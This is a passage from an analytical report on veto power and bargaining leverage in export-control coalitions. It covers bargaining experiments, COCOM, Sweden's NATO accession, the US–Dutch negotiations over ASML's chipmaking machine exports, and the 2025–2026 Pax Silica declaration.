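| Veto player proposing, delay costs 5% | 33 | 92 | 62 |
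| Veto player responding, delay costs 5% | 33 | 80 | 52 |
| Proposer under majority rule, delay costs 10% | 33 | 69–70 | about 58 |
| Proposer under unanimity, delay costs 10% | 33 | 38–40 | mostly 31–37 |
| Seller earning $5 a round | 33 | 74 | 41–43 |
| Seller earning $1 a round | 33 | 16 | 24–30 |

*The second to fourth rows count only deals or proposals that left one member with nothing. The last two rows are average prices in completed games.*

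Veto players' shares were about halfway between an equal split and the predicted share, or slightly less. The higher-income seller's share was only about a fifth of the way from an equal split to the prediction. An indispensable supplier should therefore be sceptical of any model that predicts it will get four fifths of the surplus. The prediction that three indispensable members will get roughly a third each has been much more accurate, but fairness and self-interest would both lead to that division, so the experiments can't show which of them produced it.

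Fairness mostly benefited people whose consent the proposer needed. In the first Nottingham game, 35 per cent of groups divided the points equally among all their members. In the last game, only 4 per cent did, because most groups had learned to leave out members whose votes they didn't need. Miller and Vanberg saw the same change under majority rule but not under unanimity. A replaceable chipmaker could therefore do better than theory predicts if the others include it, but it cannot rely on their sense of fairness to be included.

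People's idea of a fair share also changes when they have helped to create the money. Andrzej Baranski had players contribute to a common fund and then bargain over it, and they received shares in proportion to what they had put in. Merkel and Vanberg had players earn the fund by working, and the divisions fell between equal shares and shares proportional to each person's work. Governments in a chip coalition could argue at length about who contributed what. The Netherlands could point to the EUV machines, and the United States to its chip designs or the cost of defending Taiwan.

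### From students to governments

The direction of these effects is more likely to carry over to governments than the percentages. Taking away a player's veto reduced its share, and requiring unanimity made people refuse more often. Both results follow from the structure of the bargaining, which governments also face. The size of the shares depends more on who is bargaining and for how much. A student who refuses 30 per cent of £20 because it seems unfair gives up £6. A government might be more willing to accept an unfair share if it were worth several billion euros, or less willing if voters would see it as a humiliation.

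In nearly all of these games, a player who refused could end up with nothing, or with a smaller sum to divide, but the proposer could not punish it, as a state might by imposing a tariff or withdrawing military protection. The experiments therefore measure the value of a veto when the proposer can't punish refusal. They can't show whether a threatened supplier would give in, as Nash's rule implies, or keep refusing because it resented the threat.

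Most of the experimenters also changed the groups after every game so players could not build reputations, but governments deal with the same partners for decades. Nunnari also tested his model of repeated bargaining in the laboratory, where the veto player's share rose gradually, as predicted, and faster in less patient groups. A single deal could thus understate what a chokepoint state gains over many years of export-control talks.

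Other repeated games fit the standard theory badly. Agranov, Tergiman and Christopher Cotton compared a game in which the proposer kept the role for as long as a majority supported it with one in which a new proposer was chosen at random each time. The theory predicts the same outcome in both. In the first game, proposers stayed in place for long stretches and took more than the others. In the second game, most groups divided the money equally among all members. Players rewarded and punished one another for past behaviour, which the theory assumes they don't do. The United States is closer to the proposer in the first game, because it is a convener that keeps control of the agenda while enough partners support it.

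A student also decides alone and keeps the money. A Dutch minister negotiating over ASML's licences has to satisfy a parliament and a company that would bear much of the cost, and may turn down a division that would benefit the country as a whole. Miller and Vanberg acknowledge a related weakness in their experiment, which let participants hold out only by voting no. Governments can also stall or send a proposal back to their parliaments, and companies can lobby them to do so.

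## What holdouts obtained in COCOM and NATO

Outside the laboratory, a veto's effect is easiest to see in alliances that require every member's consent. COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, restricted Western sales to the Soviet bloc and China during the Cold War, and its members bargained for decades over what to embargo. NATO waited almost two years for Turkey and Hungary to accept Sweden as a member.

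### An embargo that any member could block

COCOM began work in January 1950 with seven members, including the Netherlands, and had 15 by 1953. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes it as an informal arrangement without a treaty. The members kept common lists of goods they would not sell to communist countries without the committee's permission. They had to agree unanimously to change a list or allow an exception. But as the CIA's *COCOM Book Cable* (released in 2008) explains, no decision was legally binding, so a government could still sell what it liked.

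The surplus was the amount by which the embargo reduced Soviet and Chinese military strength, and a single member could shrink it by continuing to sell. A member that broke with the others kept its trade with the East, less whatever it lost through any American punishment.

A veto over changes helps whoever prefers the existing rule. A European government could keep a new item off the embargo list, but once an item was listed, the United States could keep it there by itself. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the review of 1959 and 1960 describes a holdout that failed for this reason. Britain wanted looser controls on two kinds of electronic equipment, and the Americans were prepared to relax them. France would accept that compromise only if the Americans also made concessions on three other items. The Americans refused, and all five items stayed on the list.

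Exceptions also needed every member's approval. COCOM considered 1,087 requests in 1977 and rejected only 31, and the United States objected to 30 of those. From 1974 to 1976 the committee rejected 70 requests, none of them American, although the United States had submitted 43 per cent of all requests. The other members had the same veto but evidently didn't use it to retaliate. This may be partly because Washington screened its own exporters' requests before sending them to the committee.

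A member that objected to a sale could also win conditions on it. Gong (2025), in *Computers for China*, describes how the French subsidiary of an American company sold China a Cyber 172, a powerful computer for oil exploration. The company applied for American approval in May 1975, and the French government pressed for a quick decision. The United States approved the sale and dropped its objection in COCOM only in October 1976, after the company had offered to keep a technician on site for 18 months as a safeguard.

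Japan won a smaller concession in 1978, when the United States asked COCOM to approve the sale of an IBM computer to China. The Japanese argued that they should make the request because IBM Japan had assembled the machine, and West Germany supported them. The Americans withdrew their request, Japan submitted its own, and COCOM approved it.

### American aid and the British exit

In COCOM's early years, Washington's most obvious threat was to stop aid to Western Europe. The Battle Act, which Congress passed in 1951, provided for ending aid to countries that sold embargoed goods to the communist bloc.

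| Year | American aid to Western Europe | Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe | Items on COCOM's embargo list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | $6.3 billion | $1.8 billion | 86 (November) |
| 1952 | $2.4 billion | $1.7 billion | 285 (January) |
| 1954 | $2.9 billion | $2.0 billion | 170 (August) |
| 1955 | $2.0 billion | $2.5 billion | – |

*Aid includes military aid. Trade is exports plus imports. The 1949 list predates COCOM's first working day.*

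A dollar of trade benefits a country much less than a dollar of aid, because only the profit from trade is a gain. So even in 1955, losing American aid would probably have hurt Western Europe more than losing its eastern trade. But cutting aid would also have weakened the allies that Washington was arming against the Soviet Union, and Washington never cut any under the Battle Act. The law let the president continue aid if stopping it would damage American security, and a COCOM exception gave him grounds to continue it. The Office of Technology Assessment could not tell whether the threat of losing aid had made the allies comply or Washington had avoided a confrontation.

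The number of embargoed items fell between 1952 and 1954. Europeans were pressing for a shorter list, but the Korean War had also ended, so the fall does not show exactly how much their pressure achieved.

Japan was less able to refuse. It relied on American aid and military protection, and the occupation had only just ended when it made a secret agreement with Washington in September 1952. Acheson (1952), in *The Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices*, reported that Japan's controls on trade with China would remain stricter than those of almost any other country. In return, Japan could move many goods from its embargo list to a list that required only a Japanese licence. According to *Japan's Postwar Economy*, the government released about 270 items in 14 steps between 1952 and 1954.

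The allies obtained their clearest concession by ignoring COCOM's controls on trade with China. These were stricter than the controls on the Soviet Union, a gap known as the China differential, and the United States had blocked every attempt to revise them. Members instead requested exceptions, and the value of the embargoed goods they asked to ship to China rose from $3 million in 1954 to more than $79 million in 1956, according to Kalijarvi (1957), in *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Economic Affairs*. He warned that the dispute could divide the United States from Britain and France.

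On 30 May 1957 Britain announced that it would apply the Soviet list to China. Other members quickly followed, and in July Japan freed another 272 items. Within a week of the British decision, President Eisenhower told reporters that he saw little advantage in keeping the differential, according to the editors' notes to *Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower* (1957). The United States could use its veto to prevent a vote to relax the controls, but not to stop Britain from exporting.

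Members rarely defied COCOM openly. COCOM allowed a member to override a refusal by citing its national interest, and members did so only about 12 times in 30 years. That figure leaves out the difficult cases that governments settled privately or never submitted.

### Sweden's application to NATO

Sweden and Finland applied to join NATO in May 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and all 30 members had to approve. Their membership would strengthen the alliance's defences in northern Europe. Turkey would share in that benefit, but if it refused, it would keep NATO's protection and Sweden would remain outside the alliance. Individual allies could promise to help Sweden in a war, but they could not admit it without Turkey's approval.

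Turkey wanted tougher action against the PKK, a Kurdish militant group, as well as extraditions and an end to the arms restrictions that several countries had imposed after its 2019 operation in Syria. In the *Trilateral Memorandum* (2022), signed with Turkey on 28 June, Sweden and Finland promised to act against PKK fundraising and recruitment and to adapt their rules on arms exports. According to The Local's *What's in the agreement?* (2022), they also promised to withhold support from the YPG, a Kurdish militia in Syria, and to handle Turkish extradition requests quickly and thoroughly, though they didn't commit to granting them.

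*Türkiye Approves Sweden's Accession to NATO* (Spancerska, 2024) reports that Finland joined in April 2023 without having met some of Turkey's demands, including those on extradition. Sweden had to wait, and by July it had amended its constitution, changed its laws and resumed arms exports to Turkey, according to a joint statement published by NATO (2023). In the statement, Sweden also promised to support Turkey's stalled bid to join the European Union, a closer customs union and easier visas. In exchange, President Erdoğan agreed to send Sweden's accession to the Turkish parliament.

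By then the dispute also involved American fighter aircraft. Turkey had asked to buy F-16s in October 2021, months before Sweden applied to NATO. The Biden administration supported the sale, but leading members of Congress objected, partly over human rights. Erdoğan made ratification depend on the sale, and some members of Congress would not approve it until Turkey ratified. Daily Sabah, a Turkish newspaper, noted that the White House never formally linked the two, but it apparently did so in private. Global Voices' *Turkey's sweet F-16s deal* (2024) cites a New York Times report that Secretary of State Antony Blinken told Turkey at least three times that it would not get the jets without approving Sweden.

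Neither Turkey nor the United States wanted to move first. JURIST's *Türkiye formally endorses Sweden NATO membership after Erdogan approves parliamentary ratification* (2024) reports that Turkey's parliament approved Sweden's NATO membership on 23 January 2024, Biden wrote to congressional leaders the next day, and Erdoğan signed the day after that. The State Department waited until the signed ratification had reached Washington, and hours later approved the sale to Turkey of 40 new F-16s and upgrades for 79 older ones, worth $23 billion. Lee's *U.S. approves sale of fighter jets to Turkey and Greece* (2024) reports that it also approved $8.6 billion of more advanced F-35s for Greece, Turkey's regional rival.

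Hungary was now the only member that had not ratified Sweden's accession. Its government complained that Swedish officials had been hostile to it over the rule of law. On 23 February the Swedish prime minister visited Budapest, and Hungary ordered four more Swedish Gripen fighters, which would bring its fleet to 18. Its parliament approved Sweden's membership three days later, and Sweden joined on 7 March 2024. The process took nearly 22 months, compared with 11 for Finland.

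Hungary signed last, which is often the strongest position in theory, but its visible gains were much smaller than Turkey's. Sweden also had some leverage over Hungary, because the Hungarian air force already flew 14 Gripens and depended on Swedish support for them.

### Concessions that might have come anyway

The concession Turkey won was permission to buy, so the $23 billion it would pay is a poor measure of what it gained. Hungary also had to pay for its Gripens, and Sweden had its own reasons to sell them. Overt Defense's *Hungary Orders Four More Gripen Cs During Swedish Prime Minister's Visit* (2024) notes that the existing support contract was due to expire in 2026, so the two countries would have had to negotiate soon in any case.

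Sweden's government said much the same about its promises to Turkey. According to Sweden Abroad, the government's website, Sweden was already strengthening its terrorism laws, and adjusting its arms-export guidelines was part of becoming a NATO member. FIIA, a Finnish research institute, also saw the arms embargo as one of the points open to compromise from the start.

The argument is weaker for the F-16s. The administration had supported the sale before the final deal but could not get it past Congress. Lawmakers dropped their objections once Turkey ratified Sweden's accession. However, Scramble's *Türkiye F-16V deals approved* describes the delay over Sweden as a major obstacle in Congress, so Turkey may have won approval partly by removing a problem it had created. The best argument that Turkey made a real gain is that Sweden's application gave Washington a reason to press lawmakers who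 also had other objections. One of them, Senator Ben Cardin, said he had agreed because of Turkish commitments on human rights, so Turkey gave up more than its veto.

The holdout probably had more influence on Sweden's promises about Europe, since joining NATO did not require Sweden to campaign for easier EU visas for Turks. But Sweden could promise only its own support, and the other EU governments had made no such commitment, so its promises were easy to make and may achieve little.

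Turkey also had reason to take American threats to withhold F-16s seriously. Washington had removed it from the F-35 programme in 2019 for buying Russian air-defence missiles, according to DefenseMirror's *Turkey Signs Contract for F-16 Jets Procurement*. Without the F-16s, Turkey would have had an ageing fleet.

Two cases like these cannot establish how often holdouts succeed, because they are famous for having holdouts. Governments that considered making demands and decided against it leave little record, and almost all the other NATO members approved Sweden quickly. COCOM's records are also incomplete, because it met in secret and its members settled some of the hardest disputes elsewhere. Its figures on exceptions show how often requests failed, but not how often a government gained something by threatening to refuse. Turkey and Hungary aren't independent tests, since both were delaying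 the same application. To estimate a success rate, a researcher would need a full list of decisions that required unanimity, including those that passed without dispute, and would have to decide in advance what counted as a concession.

### Withholding a vote and withholding an input

Turkey's power over Sweden came from the treaty. Turkey did not have to produce anything that NATO needed, and withholding ratification cost it no sales. But once it ratified, it had no further hold over Sweden's accession, which helps explain the careful timing in January 2024.

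A chokepoint state with no vote is in almost the opposite position, because it can hold out again over each shipment, but its own companies lose money each time. Changing a voting rule would not help its partners, who would still lack the product.

In the 1970s, West Germany's dependence on American enriched uranium added weight to a non-binding objection in COCOM. West Germany planned to build a $600 million nuclear power plant for the Soviet Union at Kaliningrad, and the United States and Britain objected in January 1975. West Germany could legally have gone ahead, but it feared that Washington would cut off its uranium supply. It abandoned the project in March 1976, officially because of a disagreement with Moscow over electricity for West Berlin. Many observers suspected that the American objection was the real reason, though German officials later disagreed about whether COCOM had approved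 the plant.

An earlier dispute over steel pipe shows that a convener gains little by avoiding a vote if suppliers can still refuse to comply. In 1962 the United States wanted to stop its allies from selling large pipe for a Soviet oil pipeline to Eastern Europe. It knew Britain would refuse in COCOM, so it took the proposal to NATO, which adopted it. West Germany, where American influence was strongest, forced its companies to cancel their contracts. Britain ignored the NATO decision, and Washington could not stop Italy or Japan from selling similar pipe either.

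The embargo delayed the pipeline by only about a year, and the Soviet Union used the time to expand its own pipe production.

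## The talks over ASML's exports, 2018 to 2024

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to sell an EUV machine to a customer in China. The United States wanted to stop the sale, but it had lost its veto when COCOM closed after the Cold War. Members of COCOM's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, agree on a list of sensitive goods, but each government decides for itself whether to license a sale. The United States therefore had to bargain with the Netherlands, first over EUV machines and then over DUV machines. By the end of 2024 it had won most of the restrictions it was known to want. The Netherlands had won much less, and observers disagree about whether it had any real leverage.

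### The EUV machine that never shipped

The EUV machine cost $150 million, and the buyer was reportedly SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. At the time, American export law could apply to a foreign product if American parts made up more than 25 per cent of its value. The US Commerce Department audited the machine, and a source cited in Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* said its American content fell below that threshold.

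American officials instead tried to persuade the Dutch, holding at least four rounds of talks with them. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to block the sale. When Rutte visited the White House on 18 July 2019, he received an intelligence report on what might happen if China acquired the technology. ASML's licence had expired unused on 30 June, and the Dutch government did not renew it. DutchNews' *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China* (2020) reports that the American ambassador later acknowledged the campaign.

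The Dutch let the licence lapse and then neither approved nor formally refused a new one, though people often say they withdrew the licence. In a master's thesis at Leiden University, *Small state influence in high stakes games*, Van Veen (2024) points out that this stopped the exports as effectively as a ban.

Neither Reuters nor van Veen mentions any American concession in return. The Dutch may not have wanted one, because part of their government had come to share the American view. In October 2020 the Dutch defence ministry advised against exporting EUV machines, warning that two of them would help China build an independent chip industry and improve its weapons, though this advice relied partly on American security analysis.

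The episode also shows that Washington could influence Dutch licensing before it had the legal power to block the sale. But it was already considering a lower threshold, so the Dutch had some reason to expect that a refusal would not end the matter.

### From EUV to DUV

The dispute then moved to immersion machines, the most capable DUV machines, which can make chips down to the 7-nanometre generation. Wassenaar's members had taken DUV lithography off their list in 2014, when it was no longer the newest technology. Putting it back would have required every member's consent, including Russia's, so the governments of the countries that made the machines had to act separately.

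In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of American chipmaking equipment to China. *Challenges to Chokepoints* (Dylan, 2026), a study based on interviews with former officials, counts 11 types of equipment and names Lam Research as the American company that suffered most. Washington then asked its allies to adopt similar controls. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, replied in November that the United States could not simply impose such rules on the Netherlands, "because the Americans need us too".

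President Biden raised the subject with Rutte at the White House in January 2023, and the US and Dutch governments reached a deal with Japan later that month. The governments never published the terms, and some officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that "understanding" was a better word than "deal" because some details were still open, according to the think tank's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*.

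The United States settled with the Netherlands and Japan together, which kept either country from holding out as China's last source of chipmaking equipment, whether or not that was the intention.

The Dutch government published its rules on 30 June 2023. From 1 September, ASML needed a Dutch licence to export the NXT:2000i and later immersion models, according to its *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023). The legal definition covered machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less. Overlay measures how far a new layer of circuits is misaligned with the one below, so a smaller number is better.

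In October 2023 the United States extended its controls to Dutch machines with an overlay between 1.50 and 2.4 nanometres, if the buyer would use them to make advanced chips. These included the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. The Netherlands adopted its own licensing requirement for the same two models in September 2024. In December the United States added another 24 types of chipmaking tool to its controls but exempted exports from the Netherlands.

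| Date | Government | What it restricted |
|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Netherlands | EUV machines, by not renewing ASML's licence |
| October 2022 | United States | 11 types of American chipmaking equipment |
| January 2023 | United States, Netherlands and Japan | Advanced equipment, under an unpublished deal that included DUV immersion machines |
| June 2023, in force September | Netherlands | NXT:2000i and later immersion machines |
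| October 2023, in force November | United States | NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, for advanced chip production |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, under Dutch instead of American licences |
| December 2024 | United States | 24 more types of tool, including some made abroad, with the Netherlands exempt |

### How American law reaches a Dutch machine

ASML builds its machines in the Netherlands, so the October 2023 rule needed a legal connection to the United States to cover them. American regulators have two main ways to establish one.

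The United States can require a licence for a foreign machine based on the American parts it contains. Under the de minimis rule, the threshold is 25 per cent of the machine's value, so a $100 million machine with $10 million of American parts could go to China without an American licence. The October 2023 rule reduced the threshold to zero for the lithography machines it covered, so any American content was enough. The text of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), exempts a machine from the zero threshold if the exporting country has the same machine on its own control list.

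US export rules can also apply to a product because of how it was made. The foreign direct product rule covers certain foreign goods made with American technology, software or equipment, even if they contain no American parts. The United States uses it to keep the most advanced AI chips from reaching China wherever they are made, since nobody can make them without American software or tools. *A Chip War Made in Germany?* (Germann, Rolf and colleagues, 2024) describes the October 2023 lithography rule as an extension of the foreign direct product rule, but the published text changes the threshold for American content instead.

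The American rule exempted countries with equivalent controls, so the Netherlands could either require ASML to ask the Dutch government for permission to sell the older machines or leave it to ask Washington. ASML could no longer sell them freely if the Dutch government refused to act. The rule had thus lowered the Dutch disagreement payoff before the two sides discussed these machines again, and Washington did not need to offer a concession to make Dutch controls attractive.

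When the Dutch adopted those controls in September 2024, Reuters' *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* (2024) said the decision effectively took back oversight. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) called it a "technical change" with no expected effect on the company's finances. The Dutch government could now decide each license application itself, which might matter if it later disagreed with Washington about a particular customer.

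The December 2024 rules offered a similar choice through the foreign direct product rule. They covered equipment made in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, where some American toolmakers had moved production. The Netherlands was exempt because Washington expected it to adopt matching rules, according to van Gerven (2024), in *ASM, ASML and Nexperia not impacted by new US semicon export crackdown*. However, Dylan notes that the new rules still applied to ASML machines re-exported from some other countries.

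### Why ASML cannot do without American technology

The American content of ASML's EUV machine fell below the 25 per cent threshold, but the machine would not work without it. Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, builds the light source, in which a laser from TRUMPF hits droplets of tin to produce extreme ultraviolet light. Another subsidiary, in San Jose, makes the tools that find defects in the finished wafers, and the machines rely on chips that American companies design with American software.

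These parts give Washington the same kind of power over ASML that ASML's machines give the Netherlands over chipmakers. The 25 per cent threshold missed this dependence because it measured only the parts' share of the price, but a threshold of zero captures it. ASML owns Cymer, but this does not help the Dutch much because the factory is in California and subject to American export law.

ASML's monopoly began with American research. After Congress cut funding for EUV research in 1996, Intel set up a consortium to continue it. ASML had its own research group with Zeiss, and the two groups merged in 1999. Tensions with Japan kept Nikon and Canon out. ASML received a licence to make EUV machines, and two years later it bought Silicon Valley Group, the leading American lithography company. That left ASML as the only lithography company with access to the American patents.

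Most of these examples concern EUV, but the talks from 2022 to 2024 were about DUV. The American connection was evidently strong enough to require American licences for these older machines too, since ASML accepted that it needed them until the Dutch took over licensing.

### What the Netherlands may have gained

Washington restricted its own companies before it had Dutch consent. Alan Estevez, who ran American export controls, said the United States had acted alone "as a down payment" while it talked to allies (The Diplomat, 2023). A former official told Dylan that the controls were a bet that the Dutch would agree quickly. The controls also addressed a Dutch complaint that American etching and deposition tools were helping Chinese chipmakers manage without EUV.

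Dylan objects that Washington would not have adopted the controls unless it expected them to hold back Chinese chipmaking. That is probably right, but the same controls could both hurt China and win over an ally. The timing is more informative. If the United States wanted only to hurt China, it had good reason to wait for the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies could otherwise have filled some of the gap that American firms left. CSIS calls the decision to move first a gamble that could have backfired disastrously.

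The gamble should have strengthened the Dutch position, because failed talks would have hurt the United States more once American toolmakers had lost Chinese sales. Yet the Dutch agreed in under four months, and apart from the American controls themselves, the known concessions mostly concerned when the Dutch rules would begin and which machines they would cover.

The delay helped ASML. Dutch licensing began about seven months after the January 2023 deal, and the government then issued licences that let ASML keep shipping the restricted models until January 2024. Reports cited by Dylan put shipments to China at 21 DUV machines in October 2023 and 16 in November. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023, and its share of immersion machine sales from 26 per cent to 45 per cent.

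It is unclear whether those figures reflect a concession made to win Dutch consent. Dylan found that the two governments had agreed on the timetable in advance, and sees the delay as part of a coordinated process. This does not rule out Dutch leverage, because a convener can also make a concession by agreeing to a slow timetable. Only the unpublished terms, or a record of what each side first asked for, could show whether the Dutch had to bargain for those months.

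The extra licences look less like an American concession, because officials in Washington were angry when they learned how many machines ASML was shipping. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo raised the shipments with the company's chief executive, Peter Wennink, in November 2023. The Dutch government was also surprised by the scale of the sales, and Rutte reportedly reprimanded Wennink. The government then partly revoked the licence for two models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) says this affected only a small number of Chinese customers.

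Sales to China also did not fall after the extra licences ended. China's share of immersion machine sales reached 70 per cent in 2024, and its share of ASML's total sales also rose. Much of the increase must therefore have come from machines and customers that the controls still allowed. The narrow scope of the rules was probably worth more to ASML than the delay.

The Dutch government helped keep the scope narrow. Van Veen's thesis describes how ministers used ASML's technical knowledge to argue for precise controls on the most advanced machines, leaving out those that make simpler chips for cars and refrigerators. Some of the benefit was lost 11 weeks after the Dutch rules took effect, when the American zero-threshold rule reached the older immersion machines. But that rule applied only to advanced chip production, so ASML could still sell those models to ordinary Chinese factories.

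The Netherlands may also have gained some protection from China. It had a lot of trade to lose, with imports from China worth €61 billion in 2022 and exports to China worth €20 billion. Dylan suggests that the October 2023 rule let the Dutch tell Beijing that Washington had left them no choice. If so, the government may have preferred an American rule to one of its own, although it adopted the same restriction 11 months later.

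### What former officials said

Dylan, who previously led policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, spent a few weeks researching the talks and interviewing senior former officials from both governments. Dylan grouped their answers to particular questions and counted the reasons that came up at least once in the transcripts. Dylan chose ASML because leverage was most likely to appear there. If such a strong chokepoint gave its government little influence, weaker ones should give even less.

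The interviews support the view that, without American pressure, the Dutch would not have restricted DUV machines when they did. They also suggest that Washington could have pushed harder. Former American officials said they could easily have used the foreign direct product rule from the start, and one called it a "pistol on the table". Several regretted not moving faster.

Dylan asked why they had waited. The main reason was the Biden administration's commitment to working with allies. Some officials also worried that foreign companies would redesign their products to avoid American parts, which many businesses had warned about in comments to the Commerce Department on the October 2022 rules. None of the former American officials mentioned fear that the Netherlands would retaliate, for example by holding back EUV machines.

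This is the strongest evidence against Dutch leverage, but the sample is hard to judge. Dylan does not say how many people took part, and the article previews a paper that Dylan described as forthcoming. Officials may also prefer to say that they respected an ally rather than feared one. The American interviewees spoke after ASML's sales to China had embarrassed them, which may have made a tougher policy seem easier than it did at the time.

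Another problem with using retaliation as the test is that a holdout doesn't have to threaten its partner's supplies. The Netherlands could have kept licensing DUV machines for China, and Washington's years of lobbying suggest that it took this possibility seriously. The officials' reasons for waiting also gave the Dutch some protection, because coercion would have hurt Washington too, through damage to the alliance and the loss of future sales.

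But the protection depended on who was in office in Washington, because an administration that cared less about its allies' goodwill would have less reason to hold back. The Netherlands could influence how much ASML relied on American parts over many years, but it could not make an American administration value the alliance.

Dutch officials also had advantages that did not depend on the chokepoint. The interviewees mentioned a small team with enough technical knowledge to argue with the Americans in detail, close cooperation with ASML, and Rutte's personal attention. Another government would need similar expertise to use a chokepoint well, even if its supplier were just as hard to replace.

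### Three conditions for leverage

From this case, Dylan derives three conditions that a middle power, meaning a state well below the United States and China in strength, must meet to have meaningful leverage:

1. It controls something that the leading powers cannot easily replace.
2. Losing access would cost the leading power more than it would cost the middle power.
3. The middle power can withstand escalation for long enough, whether in the same supply chain or in another area such as finance or security.

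The Netherlands clearly meets the first condition for EUV machines, but less clearly for the DUV immersion machines that the talks were about, because Nikon makes those too. The other two conditions are much harder to meet. If the Dutch stopped delivering EUV machines, American chip designers would suffer badly, but so would ASML, and Washington could respond by cutting off the supply of parts or reducing its military support. One interviewee said using ASML in this way would require the Dutch to accept more risk than they had been prepared to.

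A state that met these conditions could win an open confrontation. Under Nash's rule, a state can gain something without meeting them, since even the party with more to lose from a breakdown gets something. The Dutch record fits that prediction better than it fits the view that the Netherlands had no leverage. The Netherlands affected the timing and scope of the controls, and later recovered the right to issue the licences, but it did not prevent any of the main restrictions.

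Van Veen reaches a similar conclusion from government documents and ministers' public statements up to January 2024. Every Dutch policy change followed an American change or request. The ministers emphasised ASML's importance and avoided naming China in their regulations. They also tried to bring in the European Union but failed, partly because few other member states made comparable machines and joining in would have risked angering China for little benefit. So ASML's monopoly gave the Netherlands something to bargain with, but it also left the country without partners who might have made it harder to punish. Van Veen acknowledges that nobody can measure Dutch influence properly while both governments' original aims remain secret.

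The German case suggests that companies dependent on American technology can still be slow to comply with American controls. Germann and colleagues studied Siemens, Merck and the toolmaker SÜSS MicroTec, all of which rely heavily on American facilities, suppliers or technology. The companies delayed compliance or moved operations to reduce their legal exposure. The study attributes this to their ties with German carmakers, which have much to lose in China. Germany had not reached a formal agreement with Washington by 2024. ASML would have found the same tactics harder because it was larger and the Dutch and American governments were watching its shipments closely.

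A chokepoint can also attract demands on its host. The commentator guywj, in *The Limits of Leverage*, argues that ASML has probably led to the Dutch being pushed around more. Van Veen raises the same possibility. ASML brings the Netherlands jobs and income, but without a lithography industry the country would have had no machines for Washington to restrict. What the Dutch obtained may therefore only have reduced a loss that ASML exposed them to.

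CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* took the opposite view in March 2025, arguing that unilateral American controls would have limited effect while the Netherlands, Japan, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan held important chokepoints. Washington's behaviour supports this view, because it repeatedly exempted countries that would enforce similar rules themselves. A licensing office in The Hague can watch a Dutch company more easily than one in Washington can, and is less likely to give that company a reason to remove American parts from its products.

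But the Dutch could not treat any settlement as final. Nine months after the January 2023 deal, the United States extended its rules to machines that the resulting Dutch controls had left out. By April 2024 it was asking the Netherlands to stop ASML from servicing some machines already in China, according to Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024). In January 2025 the new Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, said the Biden administration had "pushed very hard" and he expected the same from Donald Trump, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025). The older DUV machines were still in dispute in April 2026, when the Republican chairman of the House China committee urged the administration to curb ASML's sales of them to China.

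## Pax Silica and the MATCH Act, 2025 to 2026

While the United States and the Netherlands were still arguing over older DUV machines, Washington was recruiting allies for a broader coalition. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a declaration on AI supply chains. In April 2026, members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act, a bill that would put allies' chipmaking machines under American export controls if the allies did not adopt similar controls. The Dutch government signed the declaration in June 2026 but opposed the bill throughout the autumn.

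### A declaration that needed no particular signature

Pax Silica's signatories promise to cooperate across the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and models, and to keep sensitive technology away from countries of concern. *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (Darroch, 2026) describes the aim as coordinating supply chains and relying less on Chinese technology. The declaration isn't binding. It does not oblige any government to grant or refuse an export licence, and it gives no member a claim on another's chips.

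*Pax Silica* (Socialist Voice, 2026) lists the first seven signatories as the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The number has since grown to about 25. Because the declaration took effect with the first seven, no later signatory could block it. It operates even without Taiwan, which has not signed.

The drawback of this design is that members promise very little. A package that every member had to ratify could have drawn larger contributions, as in Uchiyama's model, but it would also have allowed holdouts.

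If a signature is worth the same amount to the convener whenever it comes, its Shapley value is exactly that amount, and nobody gains by signing last. The Dutch signature probably added little to the coalition's supplies. ASML was already selling EUV machines to TSMC, Samsung and Intel, and could have continued even if the Netherlands had never joined. The American gain was mainly political, since a chip coalition looked incomplete without the country that hosts ASML. A Dutch refusal would have caused some embarrassment in Washington, but this gave the Netherlands little bargaining power.

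### Early and late joiners

Japan and South Korea signed the Pax Silica declaration at the start. The Netherlands was at first a "non-signing partner", taking part without endorsing the declaration. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India signed before it did. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed in Washington in late June 2026, and the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced the European Union's signature on 25 June. Germany has also joined.

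In November, ten members signed a second document, the San Francisco Declaration, which is meant to prevent the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) lists the signatories as the original seven plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. According to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), the declaration provides for five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions.

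| Member | Main chokepoint | Signed Pax Silica | Signed the San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Lithography machines, chemicals | December 2025 | Yes |
| South Korea | Memory | December 2025 | Yes |
| Netherlands | EUV machines | June 2026 | No |
| European Union | None of its own | June 2026 | No |
| Germany | Optics and lasers for EUV | 2026 | No |

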